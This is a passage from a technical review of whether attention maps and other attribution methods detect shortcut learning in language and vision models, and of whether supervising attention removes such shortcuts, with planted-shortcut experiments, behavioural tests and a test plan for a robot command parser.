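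Some searches look for the model components responsible for a shortcut instead of the words involved. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that switching off attention in middle-to-late layers made several models more accurate on negated prompts, which suggests that a shortcut operates there. Muhumuza and Kalenzi studied two more vision transformers and found heads that attend to the corners of X-rays in 88% and 80% of the images. As with their first model, this shows where the heads attend but not whether that affects the diagnosis.

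Other researchers try to weaken shortcuts without naming them. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) gives less weight to training examples whose gradients point away from those of a validation set or concentrate on the words of the answer. The comparison with the validation set could miss a shortcut that the validation set also contains. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) trains models to favour relationships that hold across several groups of data, much as Wang and colleagues compare two datasets. Tests on De-Arteaga and colleagues' biographies and on the reviews with actors' names showed that this can reduce reliance on shortcuts, but the method needs careful tuning when features carry real meaning.

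The same problem arises in reward models, which score answers during the training of language models. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses counterfactual edits to narrow the possible biases to six. It then adds each bias to rejected answers without improving their substance and retrains the reward model to keep rejecting them. This made three reward models more resistant to answers that exploit these biases, and it required no attention maps.

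## How often are such diagnoses right, and which tests confirm them?

Nobody knows how often attention maps give the right diagnosis for ordinary models, because nobody knows which shortcuts those models use. Experimenters therefore plant a shortcut themselves and check whether attention reveals it. In the most direct experiment of this kind on text, the attention weights mostly did not. Tests of a model's behaviour provide better evidence, and many of them require few resources.

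### Planting a shortcut

In the basic design, experimenters train two models, one on data with a known artefact that predicts the label and the other on the same data without it. A useful explanation method should highlight the artefact when applied to the first model but not the second.

The first model might still ignore the artefact if the rest of the input predicts the label too. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, prevent this by weakening the original link between inputs and labels. With two labels, they keep each example's label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A model that does not use the artefact can then expect an accuracy of at most

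$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1-r)$$

When r = 0.5, the labels are random, so a model that scores far above 50% on new examples must be using the artefact. Chance typically moves the score on 1,000 test examples by only about 1.6 points either way, which is too little to explain such a result.

Other experimenters leave the original labels alone and check afterwards that the model learned the shortcut. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) counts a shortcut as learned only if the model does significantly better on recordings with the planted sound than on the same kind of recordings without it. Without this check, the test would penalise an explanation method for missing a shortcut that the model never used.

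### Attention missed a shortcut made of "a" and "the"

Zhou and colleagues tested attention on 12,000 beer reviews, using a BiLSTM with the same kind of attention as the robot parser. They labeled each review positive or negative at random, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative, so that only the articles predicted the label. The model scored over 97%, so it must have relied on the articles, and a faithful map would put nearly all its weight on them. The articles received 8.6% of the weight, slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

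This is almost the reverse of the robot parser's case, where "the" had most of the attention weight but may only have been passing on information about the verb. Here the model depended on "the", but the map didn't show it. The cause may well be the same mixing of information between hidden states.

In a second experiment, the articles in only one half of each review matched the label. The articles in the other half were all the same randomly chosen word, so they gave no information about the label. The results are averages over eleven training runs.

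| Articles that matched the label | Weight on matching articles | Their share of words | Weight on irrelevant articles | Their share of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.3% | 7.9% | – | – |
| First half only | 15.9% | 4.1% | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Second half only | 12.0% | 3.8% | 12.6% | 4.1% |

In the last row, the irrelevant and the decisive articles both received about three times their share of the weight, so a reader of these maps would have had no reason to suspect one half more than the other.

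The results also varied widely between runs. When the first half mattered, the standard deviation of the weight on matching articles was 25.7 points. One model put almost all its weight on the right articles, but the pattern did not persist when the experimenters trained ten more models. The robot parser's preference for "the" may be no more stable.

Articles such as "the" are hard to detect as a source of bias because they occur throughout a review and any one of them is enough to give the answer. A single telling word may be easier to find. The actors' names that Eshuijs and colleagues planted stood out, but not on raw attention weights alone.

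Zhou and colleagues had more success with rationale models, which first select some words and then classify the text from those words alone. All but one of these models selected almost the best possible set of articles. The classifier does not receive the other words, so information outside the explanation has fewer ways to affect the prediction. But when half of the articles were irrelevant, the models sometimes selected the wrong ones.

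### Do other measures of importance do better?

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted shortcuts in film reviews and in Wikipedia comments that people had labelled for toxicity. They excluded attention, citing earlier evidence that it has little predictive power, and compared four other kinds of score on a BiLSTM and BERT.

The experiments used three shortcuts. In the simplest, one made-up token determined the label. In another, that token counted only if a second one was also present. The third was a pair of tokens whose order determined the label. Each dataset with a planted shortcut was 20% larger than the original. Models trained on these datasets scored at least 99.7% on test examples whose labels could be determined only from the planted tokens, while models trained on the original data scored 50%.

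Their main measure is precision, the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted. They count only the top token when a single token was planted, and the top two when a pair was planted. The table shows precision for sentences from film reviews.

| Score | BiLSTM, single token | BiLSTM, ordered pair | BERT, single token | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
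| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients from zero vectors | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients from mask tokens (BERT) or unknown-word tokens (BiLSTM) | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| LIME with 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

No score is best in every case. Integrated gradients with a zero-vector baseline always found the single token in the BiLSTM but usually missed it in BERT. The plain gradient, which many researchers consider too crude, was nearly perfect in BERT. The low agreement between integrated gradients and main verbs in BERT intent classifiers, described earlier, could therefore be partly due to the method.

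Integrated gradients would be an obvious way to cross-check the attention map of the robot parser, which is a BiLSTM. However, the figures come from one training run per model, and the planted tokens were new to the vocabulary. A real shortcut such as "the" also has an ordinary grammatical function, which probably makes it harder to isolate.

### Shortcuts in the position of the answer

Some shortcuts involve the answer's position rather than particular words. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained BERT only on the 28,263 SQuAD training questions whose answers lie in the first sentence of the passage. Its F1 on ordinary test questions was 37.48%, compared with 85.06% after training on a random sample of the same size. The model trained on first-sentence answers scored 85.81% when the answer was in the first sentence and 12.12% when it was anywhere else.

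Splitting the test questions by position exposed this shortcut without any explanation method. Shuffling the sentences of the training passages brought F1 back to 81.90%, which is good evidence that position was the cause.

A map of word importance would be hard to interpret here, because heavy weight on the first sentence could mean that the model prefers that position or that it found the answer there. *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (2021) reports a similar limit on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several paragraphs. Importance scores revealed known shortcuts in that dataset. But reordering the paragraphs often changed the model's answer, and the researchers believe this came from a position bias that such scores cannot show.

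Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*, also compared a SQuAD model trained on examples with the answer in the first sentence with an unbiased one. They did not test attention but used SHAP, which estimates each feature's contribution to a prediction by averaging its effect over many combinations of the other features. Their method requires researchers to state a hypothesis in advance, in the form "if the input meets condition A, the explanation will meet condition B", and then measure how well the explanations fit it. This makes it harder for researchers to find what they expected in a handful of examples.

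Generalizing from a few explanations can mislead even when the explanations are correct. In *EXSUM*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) discuss a film review in which "memorable" has a SHAP score of 0.48. Only 3.1% of words at least as positive as "memorable" scored at least that high, so the example does not support a general rule about positive words. The few printed maps from the robot parser call for the same caution.

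### When nobody knows what to look for

A developer who already suspects that a model relies on a hospital tag can remove the tag and check whether the predictions change. Explanations would be most valuable when nobody suspects anything. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested that situation on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs.

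In one study, researchers planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the images of one class. To confirm that a model relied on the artefact, they added it to images that the model had put in other classes and counted how many the model then switched to the artefact's class. They treated a model as flawed if it switched more than 85% of the images, and as clean if it switched fewer than 10% for every artefact and class.

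The experimenters tested three kinds of explanation: gradient-based heat-maps, scores for how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept, and rankings of the training images that most influenced a prediction. When the experimenters knew about the tag and looked at images that contained it, the heat-maps highlighted it. When the images had no tag, as is likely when a developer doesn't know about it, none of the methods gave a reliable warning. The heat-maps also did not show the blurred background clearly, even when the experimenters knew about it.

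The heat-maps also raised false alarms. Every image contained the tag, but only the flawed models relied on it. This table shows how closely the heat-maps resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag, where 1 means identical.

| Images | Gradient, flawed model | Gradient, clean model | Integrated gradients, flawed model | Integrated gradients, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
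| Knees | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

On the dog photographs, the gradient map highlighted the tag slightly more clearly in the model that ignored the tag. Concept scores were less prone to this error.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Participants who did not know about the artefacts gave flawed models a median of 4 with no explanation and 3, the middle of the scale, with any of the three kinds of explanation (heat-maps, concept scores or influential training images). Among participants who had been warned about the artefacts, only those shown concept scores gave flawed models a median of 2. Those shown heat-maps gave flawed models a median of 3 and clean models 4, while those shown influential training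 images gave both a 3.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain more information than people can see. They trained 100 flawed and 100 clean models on images of simple shapes. In place of a human user, they trained a classifier to identify the flawed models from their explanations. They used 70 models of each kind for training and the other 30 of each for testing. An accuracy of 0.5 would be no better than guessing.

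When the artefact was a small square, the classifier was right 80% of the time using heat-maps, 89% using influential training images and 72% using concepts. It could also recognise flawed models with 84% accuracy using heat-maps of images without the square, provided those images came from the class that the square had marked.

I doubt that this rescues explanations for unknown artefacts, though it does show that the information exists.

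The classifier learned from 140 labelled models, all with the same artefact, whereas a developer usually has one model and no label. Cardozo and colleagues' criticism of the similarity scale is more convincing. In their check with artificial heat-maps, pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known artefacts and a perfect explanation scored 1.000, so small differences in the table above may mean little.

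Neither of these image studies tested attention. Among the planted experiments described here, only the one on beer reviews measured raw attention weights.

### What a false alarm costs

Even a fairly good detector can produce mostly false alarms if few models have the fault. Suppose that 20% of models use a shortcut, and that an attention map flags 80% of those and 40% of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, the map flags 160 of the 200 that use a shortcut and 320 of the 800 that don't. Only 160 of the 480 flags, or one in three, are right.

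In general, if π is the share of models that use a shortcut, s the share of those that the map flags, and f the share of clean models it flags, the chance that a flag is right is

$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

These rates are invented, and the experiments above do not provide real ones for attention. But the formula shows that the share of correct flags depends on how common shortcuts are. If 60% of models used a shortcut, three-quarters of the flags would be right. A strange map is therefore more likely to indicate a shortcut when the training set is small and visibly unbalanced, as HuRIC is.

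A second, better test helps more than a closer look at the map. Suppose a behavioural test detects 90% of the models that use a shortcut and wrongly flags 5% of the others, whatever their maps look like. Applied to the 480 models flagged by the map, it would give positive results for 144 that use a shortcut and 16 that don't, so 90% of its positive results would be right. It would still miss the 40 models with a shortcut that the map never flagged.

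### Training on part of the input

The simplest behavioural test withholds input the task should require. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Biases in Textual Entailment Datasets*, trained a classifier on SNLI's hypotheses alone and got 64% of the labels right, nearly twice the rate of guessing. On MultiNLI (MNLI), the figure was 51%. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2022) cites a more extreme case from bAbI, a collection of artificial stories with questions. On one task, a model that saw only the questions scored 91%, while the best ordinary model scored 93%.

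The score of a model trained on only part of the input describes the dataset, not a model trained on the whole input. A low score does not rule out bias in the dataset, because some shortcuts, such as word overlap between premise and hypothesis, depend on both parts.

Tan and colleagues therefore also tested models trained on whole SNLI examples, by shuffling the premises so that they no longer belonged to their hypotheses. A model that did not exploit the hypotheses should then match the original labels about 33% of the time. A simple LSTM fell from 70% to 50%, and a stronger model, ESIM, fell from 88% to 40.5%. Both seem to have used the hypotheses' wording, but ESIM relied on it much less than the LSTM did.

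### The attentiveness test

*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a general measure, the Counterfactual Attentiveness Test. The test measures whether a model's answer depends on a given part of the input and, despite its name, does not use attention weights.

For inference, they take the pairs that the model labels as entailment or contradiction, replace each premise with one from a random other pair, and count how often the label changes. Take the premise "The other men shuffled" and the hypothesis "The other men were shuffled around". If "The dog barked" replaces the premise, the answer should become neutral. With $S$ for the set of pairs that the model $f$ did not call neutral, $x_1$ for the premise, $x_1'$ for its replacement and $x_2$ for the hypothesis, attentiveness is

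$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x_1,x_2)\in S} I\big(f(x_1',x_2)\neq f(x_1,x_2)\big)$$

They average this over five random replacements per pair. A model that ignored the premise would score 0%.

On MNLI, a classifier given only the hypotheses reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 35.4% for always choosing the most common label. Models trained on whole pairs were fairly inattentive, with scores between 46.9% and 81.8%. So far, these results indicate both that the data contain a correlation between hypotheses and labels and that the models rely on it.

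In reading comprehension, partial-input scores would have wrongly suggested that models trained on the whole input used a shortcut. On three datasets, including SQuAD2.0, models given only part of the input beat the baseline by 32 to 71 points, which indicates a stronger correlation between partial input and answer than in MNLI. But models trained on the whole input changed their answers more than 95% of the time when part of it changed.

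Rising accuracy can also hide a model's growing reliance on dataset bias. GPT-3's attentiveness on MNLI fell from 92.9% with no worked examples in its prompt to 62.0% with three sets of examples, although its accuracy improved.

The test assumes that a random replacement is unrelated. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 pairs per dataset by hand and found this true for at least 92% in every dataset they kept. They dropped SNLI because the neutral label was correct for only 70% of the pairs. Its sentences are photo captions, and two random captions about a man may well contradict each other.

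A high score does not rule out every shortcut. A model that relied only on shared words would pass easily, since random pairs share few words. The test also leaves out every example that the model first classified as neutral.

### A test plan for the robot parser

This test can be more precise for the robot parser, because replacing the verb in a command usually requires a particular new frame. One can therefore check whether the parser's answer changes to the right frame. The single swap to "inspect the red shoes" raised the suspicion that the parser neglects verbs, and a larger set of swaps could show whether it does.

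1. **Try the map on a known case.** Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" on a model that is certain to use a known feature. Here, one could take the commands for two frames, shuffle their labels, and write "the" in all the commands with one label and "a" in all those with the other. If a parser trained on them succeeds and its map does not point to the articles, the map of the real parser deserves little trust.

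2. **Use the commands that already exist.** Ravuru and Srivastava screen for reliance by looking at examples in which a suspicious pattern is present but the correct label is not the one it usually accompanies. HuRIC 2.1 has at least 50 such commands, for Locating and Inspecting, that contain little besides a verb and an object. If the parser answered Taking for 10 of them when they were in the held-out part, but for only 2% of other commands that aren't Taking, the pattern would be a strong suspect.

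3. **Remove the verbs and retrain.** A second parser, trained on commands with the verb masked, would show which frame each object phrase suggests by itself. If it answered Taking for almost every object, then the rival to the verb would be the general shape of the command and not any particular noun.

4. **Cross verbs with objects.** Combine every verb in a set with every object phrase in another, then count how often the frame follows each.

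For example, one might choose six verbs, two each for Taking ("take", "grab"), Locating ("find", "locate") and Inspecting ("inspect", "check"), after confirming that they occur in the training data. Suppose that, of 20 object phrases, the verbless parser links eight to Taking, six to Locating and six to Inspecting. Pairing every verb with every object phrase gives 120 commands. In 40 of these, the verb and the object suggest the same frame, so they can't show which one a parser relies on. Three extreme parsers would label the other 80 as follows.

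| Parser | Chooses the verb's frame | Chooses the object's frame | Chooses another frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the verb | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows the object | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Always answers Taking | 24 | 32 | 24 |

The last row shows why two counts aren't enough. A parser that always falls back on Taking would seem to follow the object in 40% of the commands. The fallback shows up in the 24 commands where the parser chooses Taking although neither the verb nor the object suggests it, such as "find" with an object linked to Inspecting.

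The counts for individual verbs also matter. If the frame followed "find" almost every time but "inspect" hardly ever, the parser probably failed to learn one rare verb. If it followed neither, a better explanation would be that the parser neglects verbs. With 80 commands, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, and somewhat more in practice because many commands share a verb or an object.

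The model's handling of prepositions needs a separate, smaller test. The model should label "take the mug" and "take the mug from the table" as Taking, and "take the mug to the table" as Bringing, however much weight the attention map puts on "take".

The attention map can help choose the words for these tests. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) examines this use of importance scores and describes failures in which models relied too much on names and topical keywords. The experimenter should also test words that receive little attention, because otherwise the tests will not find influential words that the map fails to highlight.

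The whole plan would be worth running on ten parsers trained from different starting values, saving the attention map for each of the 80 conflicting commands. That would give 800 maps, each paired with an answer that did or did not follow the verb. One could then count how often the verb got little weight when the answer didn't follow it, and how often it got little weight when the answer did. The false-alarm calculation needs these two rates, and this would measure them on the parser whose maps prompted the argument.

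## Does correcting a model's attention remove the bias?

Correcting a model's attention can weaken a bias, but often it changes little except the attention map. Researchers can train a network to put its attention weight on words they choose, and such networks often do somewhat better on unfamiliar sentences. This improvement doesn't show that the networks now rely on the chosen words, and the study that tested this most directly found little evidence that they do.

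### Adding a second loss

Ordinary training reduces a single number, the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Attention supervision adds a second term for the distance between the attention weights $a_i$ and target weights $a_i^*$:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{att}}, \qquad L_{\text{att}} = \tfrac12\sum_i (a_i - a_i^*)^2$$

The number λ sets how much the second term counts. A single target word has a target weight of 1, and multiple target words share that weight equally.

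For "take the red shoes", the robot parser's attention weights on the four words were 0.001, 0.627, 0.371 and 0. With "take" as the target, the attention loss is ½(0.999² + 0.627² + 0.371²), or 0.76. If training moves the weights to 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the loss falls to 0.06.

Another version of the loss is $-\ln\sum_{i\in T} a_i$, where $T$ is the set of target words. It depends only on their total weight, not on how that weight is divided among them. In "take the jar to the table of the kitchen", the parser gave "to" a weight of 0.75 and "take" none. With both words as targets, this loss is only 0.29, but the squared version would still push weight towards "take". The logarithmic version seems better suited to commands in which the preposition determines the frame.

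Neither formula includes the hidden states. If the BiLSTM has spread the same evidence to every position, training can move all the weight from "the" to "take" without changing any answers. The attention loss would fall to zero, and the parser would still predict Taking for "inspect the red shoes".

### Parsers that memorise whole queries

Most experiments on supervising a parser's attention concern a different shortcut. A parser that turns questions into database queries can memorise a stock query for each type of question instead of learning how the parts fit together. Oren, Herzig and colleagues tested this on four text-to-SQL datasets in *Improving Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (2020). They replaced names and values with placeholders to get each query's template, then divided the data so that no template in the test set appeared in training.

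Their targets came from an automatic word aligner, so nobody had to mark words by hand. They also tried coverage, which gives the parser a running total of the attention each question word has received. This should make the parser less likely to overlook a new word in a familiar-looking question. The table shows the percentage of queries that were exactly correct. ELMo is a pretrained network that supplies word vectors adjusted for context.

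| Parser | Ordinary test | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| No additions | 74.9 | 10.8 |
| Attention supervision | 73.3 | 18.5 |
| Coverage | 75.3 | 17.0 |
| Coverage and attention supervision | 72.4 | 23.5 |
| ELMo and coverage | 76.2 | 24.1 |
| ELMo, coverage and attention supervision | 72.0 | 25.4 |

Attention supervision alone raised accuracy on new templates by an average of 7.7 points but lowered it on the ordinary test by 1.6, so a developer who ran only the ordinary test would have rejected it. When the parser already had ELMo and coverage, supervision raised accuracy on new templates by only 1.3 points and lowered it on the ordinary test by 4.2. The results also varied widely between datasets. Supervision alone raised accuracy on new templates from 12.3% to 28.3% for flight questions (ATIS), but only from 0.1% to 1.1% for questions about university courses.

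There is some evidence that the parser with attention supervision memorised less. On questions with new templates, 62.6% of its wrong answers used a template from the training data, compared with 75.7% for the ordinary parser.

On a fifth dataset, DROP, changing the data worked better than changing the attention. DROP asks questions about history and football passages, and 20 of its 111 templates account for 90% of the examples. Oren and colleagues kept at most 20 training examples per template. Their best DROP parser improved from 0.8% to 13.2% on new templates, and from 52.8% to 57.8% on the ordinary test. Adding attention supervision then lowered the score on new templates to 12.2%. Limiting the overrepresented examples might also help with HuRIC's surplus of Taking and Bringing commands, though HuRIC has only 526 sentences, so few can be discarded.

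### Alignments made by hand

Automatic aligners make mistakes, so Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2020) had two experts align questions with SQL queries by hand for *On the Potential of Lexico-logical Alignments for Semantic Parsing to SQL Queries*. Their dataset, SQUALL, has 11,276 questions from the collection used to train Neural Programmer, each with an SQL query and links between words in the question and parts of the query. For example, "the highest" is linked to the commands that sort a column and keep one row.

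In one study, researchers supervised a parser's attention with a squared loss and also trained the parser to predict which column each word refers to. On tables it had not seen, the share of queries that returned the right answer rose from 56.9% to 61.3%. When they held out a common template from training and tested on it, the share rose from 44.8% to 57.3%, averaged over ten templates. The gain on held-out templates was almost three times the gain on new tables, although some of it may come from the column predictions.

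In another test, Shi and colleagues replaced the parser's attention with the experts' alignments, even at test time. The share of exactly correct queries rose from 37.8% to 61.7%. The parser's output clearly depends on its attention, but 61.7% is a generous estimate of what better attention could achieve. The experts could see the correct query when they made the alignments, so the alignments reveal part of the answer.

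SQUALL also addresses, without using attention, the row-order shortcut that integrated gradients exposed in Neural Programmer. For "what is the next game after A?", the experts wrote a query that compares dates, even if the table was already sorted by date and taking the next row would have given the right answer. A parser trained on such queries should be less likely to learn to rely on row order.

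In *Compositional Generalization for Neural Semantic Parsing via Span-level Supervised Attention*, Yin, Fang and colleagues (2021) aligned whole phrases with parts of a program. In "add meeting with Jean's manager", the phrase about the manager corresponds to the complete list of attendees. Their training data had many requests about calendars and many about who works with whom, but few that combined the two. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a parser built on BERT.

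| Combined requests in training | Ordinary training | Word-level supervision | Phrase-level supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 33.6 | 39.7 | 46.8 |
| 32 | 53.5 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| 64 | 64.2 | 65.7 | 66.9 |
| 128 | 71.3 | 73.2 | 74.3 |

These scores are for new combined requests. On single-skill requests, accuracy stayed between 82% and 84% throughout.

The method did not help everywhere. On CFQ, a large set of artificial questions, average accuracy fell from 39.5% to 39.1%. Accuracy rose on chained questions such as "Was M1 influenced by a German writer?" but fell on questions that join several facts with "and". On ATIS, a parser that already had ELMo and coverage gained only 0.6 points, roughly what one would expect from Oren and colleagues' results.

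### Learning from human explanations

Natural language inference has no query to align attention with, so the attention targets have to come from people. Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, used about 550,000 SNLI sentence pairs for which annotators had explained the label and highlighted the important words. In the explanation for "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and "A dog is sleeping in his bed", the key words are "dog", "sleeping" and "swims". They supervised the classification token's attention in three of the twelve heads in BERT's last layer, which worked better than supervising all twelve.

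| Test set | BERT | With attention supervision |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.77% | 90.17% |
| SNLI-hard | 79.36% | 80.15% |
| MNLI (matched) | 72.28% | 73.19% |
| HANS | 56.83% | 58.42% |
| ANLI | 31.81% | 31.41% |

Two of these sets directly test whether a model relies on shortcuts. SNLI-hard contains the SNLI test pairs that a hypothesis-only model got wrong, and HANS contains pairs for which common rules of thumb about sentence structure give the wrong answer. The improvements are small, but they are averages over 25 training runs. Shuffling the targets among the words of each sentence lowered accuracy on SNLI-hard to 78.84%, below ordinary BERT, so it mattered which words received which targets.

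Still, most of the problem remains. The gap between SNLI and SNLI-hard shrank only from 10.4 points to 10.0, and 58% accuracy on HANS isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing. Attention changed much more than accuracy. Even in the layer below the supervised one, the premise's share of attention rose from 31% to 55%.

### Spreading attention more evenly

Hate-speech classifiers often treat words such as "Muslim" or "woman" as evidence of hate. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, tried to prevent this by penalising concentrated attention on any word, so that nobody has to list the risky ones. They measured the spread of a token's attention by its entropy and rewarded high entropy in every layer:

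$$H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij}\ln a_{ij}, \qquad L = L_{\text{task}} - \alpha\sum_l H^l$$

Here $H^l$ is the average entropy of the tokens in layer $l$, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With four tokens, the entropy is 0 if one token has all the weight and 1.39 if they share it equally. The penalty is weaker than this suggests, because the method first passes the weights through a second softmax. That turns weights of 1, 0, 0 and 0 into roughly 0.48, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.17, with an entropy of 1.27.

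Their test sentences fill templates such as "I love all ___" and "I hate all ___" with identity terms. Each term appears equally often in hateful and harmless sentences, so relying on the term doesn't help a classifier tell them apart. They report the AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a random hateful sentence above a random harmless one with the same term. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing.

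| Training data | BERT | With the entropy penalty |
|---|---|---|
| English tweets, misogyny | 71.0% | 80.1% |
| Italian tweets, misogyny | 47.3% | 48.6% |
| English tweets, several targets | 69.4% | 74.3% |

On the English misogyny data, a rival method that uses a list of identity terms scored 78.1%, but only 68.6% when "woman" and "women" were missing from the list. This drop is a good reason to use a penalty that needs no list.

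The last row is less encouraging than it looks. On those template sentences, the corrected classifier's F1 for the hateful class was 67.5%, only slightly above the 66.7% it would get by labelling every sentence hateful. Its F1 for harmless sentences works out at about 13%. The classifier ranks hateful sentences higher than before, but it must still be labelling most of the harmless ones as hateful, possibly because 88% of its training tweets were hateful.

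*Weigh Your Own Words* (2023) applies the same penalty to models that write replies to hate speech. Evidently, spreading attention can help, and so can concentrating it on chosen words, so it is doubtful that the benefit comes from reaching one correct attention map.

### A better map with the same reliance

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested whether supervising a model's attention makes it rely more on the target words. They trained a transformer on film-review sentences with the important words marked, and used those marks to supervise its last-layer attention. They then compared the marks with several measures of word importance, including some that the training had not targeted. In the table, agreement is the percentage chance that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one. The DecompX method follows each word's contribution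 through all the layers.

| | Ordinary model | Supervised attention | Rollout forced to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, last-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Agreement, attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| Agreement, gradient × input | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| Agreement, DecompX | 57.5 | 57.8 | 81.3 |
| F1, same kind of review | 94.4 | 94.3 | 91.1 |
| F1, IMDb reviews | 91.2 | 91.9 | 89.2 |

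Supervision made the attention map look far more human, but the other measures in the table hardly changed. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the model can satisfy the attention loss in the last layer while lower layers keep using the unmarked words. F1 on IMDb reviews still rose slightly, they think partly because fewer training runs went badly. So a better map and better results on new data, even together, do not show that the model now relies on the right words.

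For the last column, they required a close match between the marks and attention rollout, which covers every layer. All the measures moved towards the marked words, but the classifier got worse. Perhaps the marked words aren't enough to do the task, since a review's meaning can depend on context that nobody marked. These reviews weren't designed to make a particular shortcut fail, though, so we can't tell from the lower scores whether any shortcuts disappeared.

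In a similar example from hate-speech detection, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, supervised one attention head in BERT with words that annotators had marked. As they increased the strength of the supervision, a score for overlap with the marked words rose from 0.019 to 0.572. The AUC for posts that mention identity groups stayed between 0.711 and 0.722, so on this measure the method did not improve fairness, although they present it as doing so. This isn't very surprising, because the other 143 heads were not supervised and could still attend to the same words as before.

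Results also vary with the model and the task. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) supervised attention in four transformers on six datasets. This supervision sometimes helped on texts about new topics, notably with BERT, but not consistently.

Supervising attention also makes the attention map unreliable for diagnosing bias. Once training has rewarded a parser for putting weight on "take", a high weight there is no longer evidence that the parser relies on the verb. Only a test in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer can show that the bias has been removed. Stacey et al. and Attanasio et al. provide such tests for known shortcuts, and the parsing studies provide them for memorised templates.

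### Guiding language models

The largest improvement on a planted shortcut comes from a language model. In *CAT* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the model predicts lung cancer risk from a list of attributes. During training, an irrelevant attribute such as clothing size always matches a relevant one such as body weight, but one of the two tests breaks this link.

The loss compares the average attention on relevant words, $C_i$, with the average on all the others, $N_i$, and adds $\max(0, \alpha - C_i/N_i)$ at each position $i$ where a relevant word matters. It averages attention over every head and layer, which makes it harder to satisfy by changing attention in just one head or layer. In some of the experiments, α was only 0.05 to 0.3. An α below 1 can still require relevant words to get more attention than most others, because $N_i$ includes any attention sink. For example, if a start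 marker takes 80% of the attention in a 100-token prompt and the other tokens share the rest equally, then with five relevant tokens $C_i/N_i$ is about 0.19. If the start marker kept its 80%, an α of 0.3 would require the relevant tokens to get more than an equal share of the remaining 20%.

These are the accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent.

| Training set | Link intact, ordinary | Link intact, guided | Link broken, ordinary | Link broken, guided |
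|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90.50 | 94.00 | 86.25 | 89.00 |
| Medium | 93.25 | 93.50 | 64.50 | 90.50 |
| Large | 96.00 | 96.75 | 88.25 | 89.25 |

An unlucky training run might explain part of the 26-point gain on the medium set, since the ordinary model did much worse there than with either less or more data. The other two gains are under 3 points. On a harder version of the task, guidance raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B with the link broken from 25.4% to 55.9%, but raised that of the smaller TinyLlama only from 4.1% to 6.1%.

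One can also intervene without retraining. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* reports that suppressing one influential word that the model had judged irrelevant raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, from 72.3% to 81.2%. Suppressing a random word raised it only to 73.5%, and suppressing a word chosen by influence alone lowered it to 44.2%. This kind of intervention can correct individual answers, but the model keeps whatever bias it has learned.

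### Better targets or more varied data?

Target annotations can take fairly little time to produce. The experts who built SQUALL took 33.9 seconds on average to write a query and another 15.0 to align it. With alignments, the parser needed about half as many examples to reach the same accuracy, which would cut annotation time by about 28%. Aligning 5% of the training queries (about 450, or less than two hours' work) gave more than half of the improvement. These timings don't include collecting the questions, which already existed.

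Language models can lower the cost further. Han and colleagues wrote a few examples by hand and had a language model mark the relevant words in the rest, for about $0.14 per million tokens. They warn that whoever chooses the targets can introduce new biases.

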